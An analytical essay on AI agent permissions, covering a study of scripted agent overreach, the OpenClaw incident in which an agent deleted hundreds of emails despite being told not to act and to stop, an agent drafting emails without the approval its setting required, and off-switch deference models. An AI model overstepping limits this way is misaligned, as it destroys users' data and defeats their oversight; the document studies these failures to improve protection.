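Ting Yan's experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared standing rules with two other ways of giving permission. The 113 participants were Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a scripted assistant through one simulated day, including morning emails, an airport trip and evening planning.

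The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. The seven were attempts to phone the airport to confirm a flight, buy $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, post publicly that the user was travelling, read the user's bank transactions, and read the user's private messages.

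One group approved or refused all 18 actions. Another had help from an AI reviewer, which let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, the last group wrote four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five routine actions outside these categories, such as looking up the journey time to the airport, ran automatically.

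| | Approved every action | Had an AI reviewer | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that people who set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than people with the AI reviewer. The 14.5-point gap was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The reviewer blocked nothing itself and referred every case of overreach to a person, so the experiment doesn't show how well automated review works without a person.

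Participants approved by hand 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through, so lax rules were not the main problem. The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They faced 245 cases of overreach in total. Their "never" rules stopped 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 of them.

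The rules took about half a minute to write and removed seven prompts from the day. The total time saved was too small to distinguish from chance, though it would presumably grow if people kept the same rules for weeks.

Yan did not randomly assign 19 of the 35 rule-writers, who joined later, when the study was recruiting only for that group. Among participants who joined earlier, the gap between rule-writers and people who approved every action was slightly larger, at 25 points, so the later recruits don't explain the result. A more serious limitation is that the session took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages.

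### Reluctance to commit, or good reasons to ask

Yan describes the result as a gap between preference and commitment. People know they care about spending or privacy but are unwilling or unable to turn that concern into a rule that settles future cases. An "ask" rule blocks nothing, although it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never".

A more charitable explanation is that users were often right to choose "ask". A user may be happy for an assistant to pay for a taxi she requested but not to buy a lounge pass. If she can set only one rule for all spending, "allow" would let it buy the pass and "never" would stop it from paying for the taxi, so only "ask" lets her treat the two cases differently.

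Participants' earlier answers mostly support this. Before the simulated day, everyone judged two examples from each category, using the same three options. This produced 140 pairs of answers from the rule-writers, one for each rule they went on to write:

| Answers to the two examples | Pairs | Became an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Different from each other | 66 | 53 |
| Both "ask" | 52 | 51 |
| Both "allow" or both "never" | 22 | 10 |

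In 104 of the 114 cases where people wrote an "ask" rule, they had already asked for a say in both examples or wanted the two treated differently. Reluctance to commit is clearest in the last row, where people gave the same firm answer twice and still wrote an "ask" rule nearly half the time, but that row includes only ten such rules.

The private information category seems to favour Yan's explanation. Both of the day's actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without affecting the assigned tasks, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". However, they couldn't have known that both actions would be overreach when they wrote the rule, and someone who might one day want an assistant to find an address in her messages has a reason not to forbid it from reading them.

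Neither explanation accounts for what happened at the prompts. Rule-writers approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who reviewed every action, and their approval rate was higher for all seven actions. We would expect similar rates, because someone prompted by an "ask" rule faces the same choice as someone who reviews every action. Some of the difference could arise because the strictest people chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts. That can't explain all of it, because 60% of all overreach in the rule-writing group went through, even with the actions that "never" blocked included in the total.

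Haste doesn't obviously explain it either. Rule-writers spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with eight for people who approved everything and twelve for people with the AI reviewer. One speculative explanation is that writing rules may have made them feel the assistant was already under control, so they relaxed when it prompted them. However, they did not report feeling more in control than the other groups.

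Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, even if the user would welcome it. All 31 rule-writers who received the request to phone the airport approved it, and the call would probably do no harm. The public post about travelling is more worrying because it tells strangers that the user is away from home. Fifteen of 31 rule-writers approved it, compared with 7 of the 34 people who were asked about every action.

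People also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Rule-writers were prompted 56 times to approve an action after answering "never" to the matching example, and they approved it 24 times. They may have given in, or they may have found $12 travel insurance more reasonable than the "optional add-on" in the earlier question.

Another experiment could separate the two explanations by varying how specific the rules can be. Some participants would write one rule for all spending, while others could set a limit on the amount or distinguish purchases they had requested from extras. If people choose "ask" because cases differ, they should choose it much less when they can write narrower rules, but if they choose it because they are reluctant to commit, they should keep choosing it.

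The experiment would also have to vary what people know about the future, for example by showing half of them every action a rule would cover before they choose. If someone sees that she dislikes every action in a category and still chooses "ask", she isn't keeping her options open for different cases.

To explain the extra approvals, researchers would need to separate the effect of writing a rule from the effect of having one in place. They could give some participants rules written by others, so that both groups saw the same prompts. If only the people who wrote their own rules approved more overreach, writing them would be the likely cause. Asking participants afterwards which approvals they regretted, ideally with real money at stake, would show whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

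### Consistency within a context

If people want different things in different situations, an assistant might learn the pattern and spare them from writing narrow rules. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this for decisions about sharing personal data. They asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with various tools. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or they could say yes or no for now and be asked again next time.

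Users' answers depended heavily on the context. They chose "always" for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. Within a single context, many people were completely consistent. About 85% would either allow all requests about entertainment or refuse them all, and about the same share did so for smart home devices. For shopping, finance and travel, the share was between 32% and 44%.

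Some of the remaining variation also made sense. For travel, people chose "always" for about half of the requests from a weather tool, but for only 18% of those from an online storage drive, which often held passport scans and visa records. If an assistant treated travel as one category, a person who shares her destination freely but guards her passport would seem inconsistent.

The researchers then built a model that predicted each person's decisions with 85.1% accuracy, using that person's earlier decisions and those of people who had answered similarly. This suggests that much of the apparent inconsistency is sensitivity to context, since no model could predict random choices that well.

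But the figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always predicted that people would allow sharing would have been right in 69% of the test decisions. When given none of the user's earlier decisions, the researchers' model did slightly worse, at 66.9%. Decisions from one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

The test also included only "always" and "never" answers. On average, about 55% of people's answers asked the assistant to check again next time, and the researchers excluded these because they gave no firm decision to predict. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" too, so we can learn little from the model's accuracy about cases in which people want to make the decision themselves.

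The model's predictions were least accurate for people whose decisions varied most. One person was generally willing to share data about travel, health and smart home devices, but tended to refuse social, financial and shopping requests. This policy is easy to understand, but the model correctly predicted only 49% of the person's decisions. Wu and colleagues suspect that it generalized from one group of contexts to the other. An assistant with few examples of a user's decisions can therefore mistake a sensible distinction for inconsistency.

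Predictable choices can also be bad ones. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and an assistant trained on those decisions would share it too. Each person answered in a single sitting of about 18 minutes, so the study can't show whether they would make the same choices a month later.

Helen may want her assistant to send delivery confirmations but ask her about anything with a price in it, a rule she could easily state in context. Whether she writes it or an assistant suggests it, some mechanism must still make the assistant obey it.

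### An instruction that the agent lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts reproduced by Willison (2026), but the agent began deleting her emails.

Yue noticed quickly. Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what was going on, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. The agent carried on, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails before she shut it down. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*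 (Ahmed, 2026) adds that her post about the incident drew nearly 10 million views and that speakers discussed it on the main stage of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona.

The same arrangement had worked for weeks on Yue's small test inbox, and she later admitted that this had made her overconfident. Her real inbox was much larger, and it triggered a process called compaction. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. According to Yue, the summary left out her instruction.

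In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with a different agent. They told it to suggest which emails to delete without deleting any, let the session grow until the software compacted it into a summary, and then sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the instruction was missing from the summary.

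Instructions like Yue's seem especially easy to lose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined real sessions with coding agents and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover its goal by rereading its files. But a user's request to check first may exist only in the conversation, so the agent can't recover it if the summary leaves it out.

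Repeating the instruction helps, but when Wang and colleagues restated it right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. After the incident, OpenClaw apologised to Yue and told her that it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory to get explicit approval first. Even with firm wording, that rule was still text that the model had to read and follow, like the original instruction.

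With an enforced limit, the agent's model can only request an action, which separate software then allows or blocks. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the program enforces permission rules, while written instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. If such software had required approval for every deletion, Yue would have received a prompt before she lost any emails, regardless of what the summary had left out. Since she wanted only suggestions, she could also have let the agent read her inbox but not delete from it, and it could still have done the task.

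Helen already had an enforced limit, and she approved every email anyway. An enforced "ask" rule guarantees that the assistant asks first, but the user may approve the request without reading it, so only an enforced "never" rule guarantees that the assistant won't take the action.

Enforcing a rule also requires recognising which actions it covers. Software can easily stop every outgoing email, because each one passes through the same tool. Helen's narrower rule about prices would be harder to enforce. A search for currency symbols would miss an email that promised "the same rate as last year". An AI model would probably catch it, but then the limit would again depend on a model's judgment.

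Yan built a system that used an AI model to sort tools into categories from their descriptions, and tested it on a set that included deliberately ambiguous tools. Under a "never" rule, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. These errors did not affect the simulated-day experiment, because Yan had sorted its 18 actions by hand.

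### What commercial agents offer

The rules available to ordinary users are often cruder than the ones they seem to need. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They found that these products tended to make users either approve actions constantly or rely on an AI reviewer they could barely see or control.

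In ChatGPT's chat mode, users had to approve every action that needed permission and could not do so in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a web browser, had no permission settings. Codex let users turn automatic review on or off, but only for all tools at once, so they could not, for example, choose automatic review for file edits and personal approval for emails.

Claude let users choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission, much like the three choices in Yan's experiment. But with "Needs approval" on, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, and explained that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

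An unsent draft does little harm, and a user who has just asked for an email may not want a prompt about drafting it. But she couldn't turn this behaviour off except by blocking the tool. She would also have no way of knowing that "Needs approval" left some decisions to the model, so if she chose it because she wanted to see everything, she would have had less control than she thought.

Claude Cowork works with files on the user's computer. Once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder during a session, she could not revoke that permission within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session kept it and could use it again if she reopened that session.

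These products change quickly, and any of them may work differently now. The academic proposals had a similar weakness: only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it. That makes deciding once less appealing, because users may have good reason to revise a rule later, as Helen did with her first-day rule after two weeks.

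## What an assistant can learn from statements and choices

A user may have good reason to revise a standing rule but never do it. Helen's assistant could instead try to infer what she wants from her instructions, approvals, complaints and corrections, an approach researchers call preference learning. The usual methods treat people's choices as a rough guide to their preferences. An assistant that treats responses to permission prompts this way can badly misjudge what the user wants.

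### Choices with random errors

If people always chose what they preferred, one choice would settle which of two options Helen liked better. Because people make mistakes, researchers usually assume that a person chooses better options more often, but not always. The standard formula is

P(a) = e^(β × u(a)) ÷ the sum of e^(β × u(b)) over every option b

P(a) is the chance that she chooses option a, u(a) is its utility (a number for how much she wants it), and e is about 2.718. β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β = 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time if its utility is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

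An assistant can run the formula backwards. If a user approves 39 of 40 requests, the best fit is

β × (u(approve) − u(refuse)) = ln(39) ≈ 3.7

So she prefers approving by 3.7 units if β is 1, and by 7.3 units if β is 0.5. The developer can learn only the product of β and the strength of her preference from her choices, and has to assume one to calculate the other. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods treat β as fixed, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models on people's judgments.

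The formula covers more than approvals. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show that researchers can interpret comparisons, corrections and even switching a robot off as choices of this kind. For example, a user who interrupts an agent chooses stopping it over letting it continue.

The formula assumes that a person's choices reflect stable preferences, that she knows what she is choosing between, and that her errors are random and become rarer as the difference between the options grows. Helen hadn't opened the drafts, so she didn't know what she was choosing between, and her errors were not random.

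People who aren't reading tend to approve everything, because that is the quickest way to get rid of the prompt. In the formula, however, someone who pays no attention has a β of 0 and refuses half of all requests, so the chance that she would approve forty in a row is less than one in a trillion. An assistant that relied on the formula would therefore rule out inattention and conclude that Helen strongly wanted every email sent.

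A better model would include attention. Suppose a user reads some of her prompts, refuses some of those she reads, and approves all the others. If she refuses 3% overall, she may be reading every prompt and objecting to 3%, or reading one in ten and objecting to 30% of those. Her approvals and refusals would look the same in both cases, but in the second she would probably object to about 30% of all the assistant's requests if she read them.

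*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes varying the rationality parameter β so that less reliable feedback counts for less. An assistant could use this method to give less weight to approvals that take under a second. It would then learn less from careless clicks, but it still wouldn't know what the user would have decided if she had read the prompt.

### Wishes and mistakes that look alike

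Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and whatever that behaviour is, any reward function could produce it with a suitable planner.

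Applied to Helen, three extreme accounts fit her forty approvals perfectly:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | She approves regardless of what she wants |
| To approve every email | She always does what she wants most |
| To refuse every email | She always does what she wants least |

More observation would not rule any of them out, because the proof holds even if the assistant knows exactly what she would do in every possible situation.

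Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out these absurd accounts by preferring simpler explanations, because they are among the simplest. Each needs only a description of what Helen does and a short rule for turning it into wishes. A realistic account is longer because it also has to include how strong each of her biases is and when it affects her. And for any realistic account, there is another of about the same length in which she wants the exact opposite and tends to act against her own wishes.

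People still manage to judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people tend to value and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. Helen's friends would assume that a caterer doesn't want to work at last year's prices, so they would see her approval of that email as a slip. They couldn't infer this from her click alone, since it was just like the other thirty-nine.

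Asking Helen which approvals were mistakes would help, but the assistant would have to interpret her answer too. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgments of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions. An assistant that accepts her answer assumes that people mostly know and say what they want, which is sensible but can be wrong.

The practical problem is less extreme than the one in the theorem. An assistant needs to tell whether Helen is trusting or careless, but it doesn't need to consider that she secretly wants to ruin her business. It can distinguish trust from carelessness in some situations if it makes modest assumptions about both. For example, if the assistant put the price in large type at the top of the prompt, Helen would probably start refusing wrong prices if she had been careless, but would keep approving them if she didn't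 mind.

### Assumptions about how people err

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, show what an algorithm can gain from such assumptions. They allow for false beliefs and for a bias called hyperbolic discounting, which makes people give too much weight to the immediate future:

value now = value when it arrives ÷ (1 + k × delay)

Suppose k is 1 and we measure the delay in days. A person then values $100 today at $100 and $110 tomorrow at $55, so she takes the $100. But she values $100 in 30 days at $3.23 and $110 in 31 days at $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

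The main example is someone walking to lunch. She would get more out of a vegetarian café overall, but a donut shop is more tempting when she is close to it. If she doesn't foresee the temptation, she sets out for the café, passes the donut shop and gives in. If she does foresee it, she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The researchers gave their algorithm three trips, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café by the longer route. It estimated a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version without the bias inferred that she preferred donuts and had to treat the café trip as random noise.

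When 50 people judged the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is only weak evidence that people share the algorithm's view. But the example shows how a rare choice can reveal more than a common one, because few people would walk further to avoid a shop they were happy to visit.

The equivalent for Helen would be an effort to restrain herself, such as asking the assistant to hold every email about money until the evening. One such request could reasonably outweigh dozens of quick approvals, but it would not be conclusive, since she might just prefer to do her accounts then. Evans and colleagues found similar ambiguity in the walk to the café, because the long route would also make sense for someone heading to a noodle shop that she didn't know had closed.

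Helen may also have been learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches a person gradually discover which action is best for her. If the observer can assume only that her choices improve until, on average, they are almost as good as the best action, the observer can predict her best action well by copying her most recent choice, but cannot reliably learn how much better that action is than the alternatives. Learning that requires a stronger assumption, for example that she follows the noisy-choice formula and that her estimates of each option's value become accurate.

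An assistant needs to know how much Helen cares, because it has to weigh an interruption against a possible mistake. Copying her latest choice is also a poor strategy if she isn't learning. If she doesn't open the drafts, she gets almost no feedback on them, so her fortieth approval may be no better informed than her first.

None of this helps much if Helen is ambivalent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a model in which a person can call two options incomparable when the difference in utility is too small for her to discern. Under the noisy-choice formula, she would have to pick one, and her choice would count as weak evidence of a preference. A third answer would be useful on a permission prompt, but a near-tie is different from ambivalence. Helen may strongly want both quiet and control, and a small overall difference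 in utility between two arrangements would hide that.

### The impulsive and the reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues, who described the party guest and the potato chips, use their idea of two selves to model someone scrolling through posts on a platform. Each post appeals to her impulsive self with probability p, and if it does, she automatically scrolls to the next one. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay.

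The reflective self gets an average value of v from each post until it has had enough. After each post, it wants to continue with probability q. Each post also takes time that would be worth W to her elsewhere. If she visits the platform at all, then on average

posts viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the posts she wants to see, and the second covers those she sees only because her impulsive self keeps scrolling. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, the results are:

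| Chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self (p) | Posts viewed | Benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

If p rises any further, she is better off staying away, so she quits. A platform that adjusts p to maximise the number of posts she views will stop at the point where her benefit is zero. But she would also view ten posts if p were 0 and q were 0.9, because the posts would hold her real interest for longer, and her benefit would then be 10. A developer who counts only posts can't tell these cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants what is best for its users, so the problem can arise without greed.

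An assistant's developer could make the same mistake with approval rates. An assistant can get more approvals by making better requests, but it can also get them by asking when the user is busy or describing risky actions in bland terms. Training that rewarded approvals would encourage all three.

The comparison is inexact. A person who scrolls wants the next post, while Helen wanted the prompts to go away. The scroller also knows roughly how much she gets from the platform, so she leaves when it stops being worthwhile. Helen didn't know how many errors she had approved, so she could have kept an assistant that was losing her money.

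The model is also based on the assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, but reflection has its own biases. When Helen set her rule, she may have overestimated how much time she would have to read drafts, or she may have liked to think of herself as someone who checks everything. An assistant that dismissed her later complaint as impulse would keep asking her pointless questions.

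Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat every appeal to impulse as harmful. In one of their examples, posts that are harder to resist are also more valuable, and a moderate amount of temptation can be best for the reflective self. Even in that example, they count the impulsive self's enjoyment only if the reflective self shares it.

An assistant could avoid choosing between the calm Helen and the busy Helen by looking for what they agree on. Both would object to using last year's price. They disagree about how many interruptions she should accept to prevent such a mistake, which is a much narrower question for the assistant to ask her.

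### Written instructions and past choices

Ellis and Huang tested whether an AI learns more from what people write or from what they choose. Each of the 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 similar choices. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 each participant's first set of choices and gave another copy the instructions. Both copies then predicted the second set of choices.

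| What the AI had | Choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they were difficult or came from a set designed to expose departures from standard economic theory. Easy choices revealed less, presumably because most people make them the same way. Forty approvals of routine emails may be uninformative for the same reason. Helen's assistant could learn more by asking her about two borderline cases, such as a reply that offers a client a small discount.

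The instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's choices, those instructions predicted 73% of the person's later choices. But instructions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than those people wrote themselves, so not every AI can put a person's preferences into words for them.

Participants also had to decide whether an AI choosing for them should use their instructions or their past choices. Past choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Among people for whom one source was better, 56% picked it, which is not reliably different from guessing. An assistant therefore can't count on users to know which source describes them better.

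Claude's predictions from a user's written instructions differed from its predictions from her choices about a quarter of the time. When Claude had both, its prediction matched the written instructions in 67% of these conflicts, while GPT-5.4's did so in 49% of its own. Two assistants with the same evidence about a user could therefore treat her differently, and she would probably not know why.

The experiment measures success by how well the AI predicts later choices, which gives past choices an advantage over statements. If a person makes the same mistake in both rounds, an AI that predicts the mistake scores well. An assistant that had predicted all forty of Helen's approvals would have had a perfect score and still sent the wrong price. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her statements and choices differ, for instance because she is short-sighted.

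*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for email. Fifty people who regularly handle work email compared pairs of imagined messages and picked the one they would rather have an AI help draft. The messages varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Across 750 comparisons, the correlation with how strongly people preferred help was 0.60 for effort and about zero for urgency. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first.

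Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong because participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average. Predictions based on the rankings matched people's choices 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% when all four factors had equal weight and 61.3% when the weights were derived from the choices. None of these results is impressive, and the last may be too high because the weights came from the same participants' comparisons.

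The explanation they suggest is still useful. Urgent emails are memorable, and needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. Participants mentioned urgency in about 20% of the reasons they gave right after each choice, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. If Helen had explained her wishes the day after the wrong price went out, her answer would probably have been mostly about that one email too.

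Neither study measured how much independence people want an AI to have. The lottery players decided what information to give an AI, and the email users decided which messages they wanted help with, not whether the AI could send them. Neither study shows that an assistant should infer permission from behaviour. Participants in both also had to choose between two options, whereas a user can answer a permission prompt without reading what it proposes.

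### What an approval is worth as evidence

We can estimate how much an assistant learns from a single approval. Suppose that 1% of the actions it proposes are dangerous, and that users approve 97% of harmless actions and 86.4% of dangerous ones. Out of 100,000 proposed actions, we would expect:

| | Harmless | Dangerous | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposed actions | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
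| Approved | 96,030 | 864 | 0.9% |
| Refused | 2,970 | 136 | 4.4% |

An approval lowers the chance that an action is dangerous only from 1% to 0.9%, so the assistant learns almost nothing from it. A refusal is more informative because it raises the chance to 4.4%. But about 96% of refused actions are harmless, so the assistant would usually need to ask why the user refused.

The 97% is real users' approval rate for all Claude Code prompts, while the 86.4% comes from the paid testers in Anthropic's study. Real users may be more careful than the testers. If they refused half of all dangerous actions, the chance that an action is dangerous would fall from the assumed 1% to 0.5% after an approval and rise to about 14% after a refusal. But only about 5% of testers refused the planted command after 50 or more prompts. If users refused dangerous actions at that rate, the chance would stay at about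 1% after an approval and rise only to 1.7% after a refusal.

Many weak approvals add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Twenty independent approvals of the same type of action, for example, would lower the chance that it is dangerous from 1% to about 0.1%. But if the user has stopped reading what she approves, her clicks all have the same cause, and the twentieth adds almost no evidence. An assistant that counted each one separately would become too confident that the action is safe.

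A model trained on such records would wrongly learn that users want dangerous actions to go ahead, though a bit less than harmless ones. Users in this example approve dangerous actions far more often than they refuse them, so with β set to 1, the noisy-choice formula puts the utility of approving a dangerous action 1.8 units above that of refusing it, compared with 3.5 units for a harmless one. If the developer let the model skip the prompt whenever it expected at least an 80% chance of approval, it would carry out both kinds of action without asking.

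A threshold of 90% would separate them, and a model could learn the difference between the two rates from the records of enough users. But the developer would need to know which actions were dangerous to tell that 90% was the right threshold, and the approvals don't contain that information.

The mistake would also be hard to correct, because once an assistant stops asking about a type of action, users can no longer refuse it, and the record contains no further sign that anything is wrong. Better estimates would help, but they wouldn't settle whether an assistant should act on them without asking.

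### Language models as stand-ins for users

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) give some reasons for caution about simulating users with language models, which developers may be tempted to do because good evidence about users is scarce. In mid-2024, they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for each of 27 tasks, from 1 to 100. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. People had shown a similar preference in an earlier survey.

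The researchers then adapted Dietvorst and colleagues' betting experiment. They showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and told them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better one in half the trials, so an unbiased bettor would have chosen it half the time. The models bet on the algorithm more often than on the human in all six tasks, and about 70% of the time when the task was predicting students' performance. Many models bet on the algorithm even when the human was clearly more accurate.

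People in the original experiments had tended to do the opposite, so a developer who used these models in place of users would have got fairly realistic survey answers but wrong predictions of how users behave.

When Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pattern shrank and slightly reversed, so that the models' stated trust favoured algorithms slightly more than their bets did. Their average trust ratings for humans and algorithms were now close, although they rated the algorithm higher more often than not. They were much better at betting on the more accurate predictor, and their remaining bias towards algorithms was too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

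The newer models are better assistants for forecasters but possibly worse at imitating people, who still have these biases. The results also changed direction in about a year and a half, so a developer who has checked one generation of models against real users cannot assume that the next will behave the same way.

Bo and colleagues asked the models for their own judgments rather than telling them to imitate a particular user. A model given a detailed description of Helen might imitate her better. But to check whether it approved drafts as she does, a developer would still need records of what she approved and a way to tell which of those drafts she had read.

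## When an assistant should defer to an unreliable user

However well an assistant estimates what its user wants, its developer still has to decide when it should defer, which means leaving a decision to the user instead of acting on an estimate of what is best for her. The usual argument for deference is that the user knows her own wishes better than the assistant does. That argument looks weaker for Helen, who approved forty drafts without opening them.

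### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a simple version of the problem. A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a person. She knows U and the robot doesn't, but its only goal is to do well by her. It can act at once, announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. Being off counts as zero, which gives these payoffs:

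| Robot's move | If she would stop it | If she would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) stresses that the game covers any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a person, not only those in which a machine might resist shutdown. In Helen's case, the assistant's three moves are to send an email without asking, show her the draft, or leave it unsent.

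The value of deferring is how much better the robot expects to do by waiting than by taking the better of its other two options:

value of deferring = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the chance that she allows an action worth U, and E is the average over the robot's probability distribution for U.

If the person never makes mistakes, the value of deferring can't be negative. She allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, so the robot gets U when U is positive and zero otherwise. This holds even if the robot is almost sure the action is good, because waiting doesn't lower the payoff in this game and she might know something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

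The robot gains from waiting for the user's answer only if it is unsure whether the action is good. If it knows the action is good, waiting can only do harm, because she might refuse by mistake. Her answer must also depend on the action's value, U. If she allowed 70% of actions regardless of their value, waiting would be no better than deciding at random, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

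When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, the two conditions combine into one formula:

value of deferring = (variance of the robot's beliefs) × (how sharply her approval rises with U) − (size of its best guess) × (chance that she overrules that guess)

The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the user is discerning. It is close to zero when the user approves out of habit, because she approves good and bad actions at almost the same rate. The paper's example is a car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has fairly reliable information about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

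A developer can't fix this by making the robot less sure of everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches its evidence. A robot that is too unsure keeps asking about things it could have handled, and it loses more value as the number of actions it can choose from grows.

### Asking a careful user and a careless one

Suppose an action is worth +1 with a chance of 0.9 and −5 with a chance of 0.1. Acting at once is worth

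0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.40

The value of asking depends on how often the user approves each kind of action. The formula in Wängberg and colleagues suits this case because it lets a person be reliable about good actions and unreliable about bad ones. I take the approval rates from the Claude Code records and the planted-command test:

| User | Approves good actions | Approves bad actions | Value of asking |
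|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 97% | 0% | 0.87 |
| Habitual approver | 97% | 86.4% | 0.44 |
| Habitual approver after 50 or more prompts | 97% | 95% | 0.398 |

Asking the attentive user more than doubles the value of the action, while asking the habitual approver adds only 0.04. She prevents an average loss of 0.068 by refusing a few bad actions, but gives up 0.027 by refusing a few good ones. After 50 prompts, she refuses so few bad actions that the assistant would do very slightly better without asking her.

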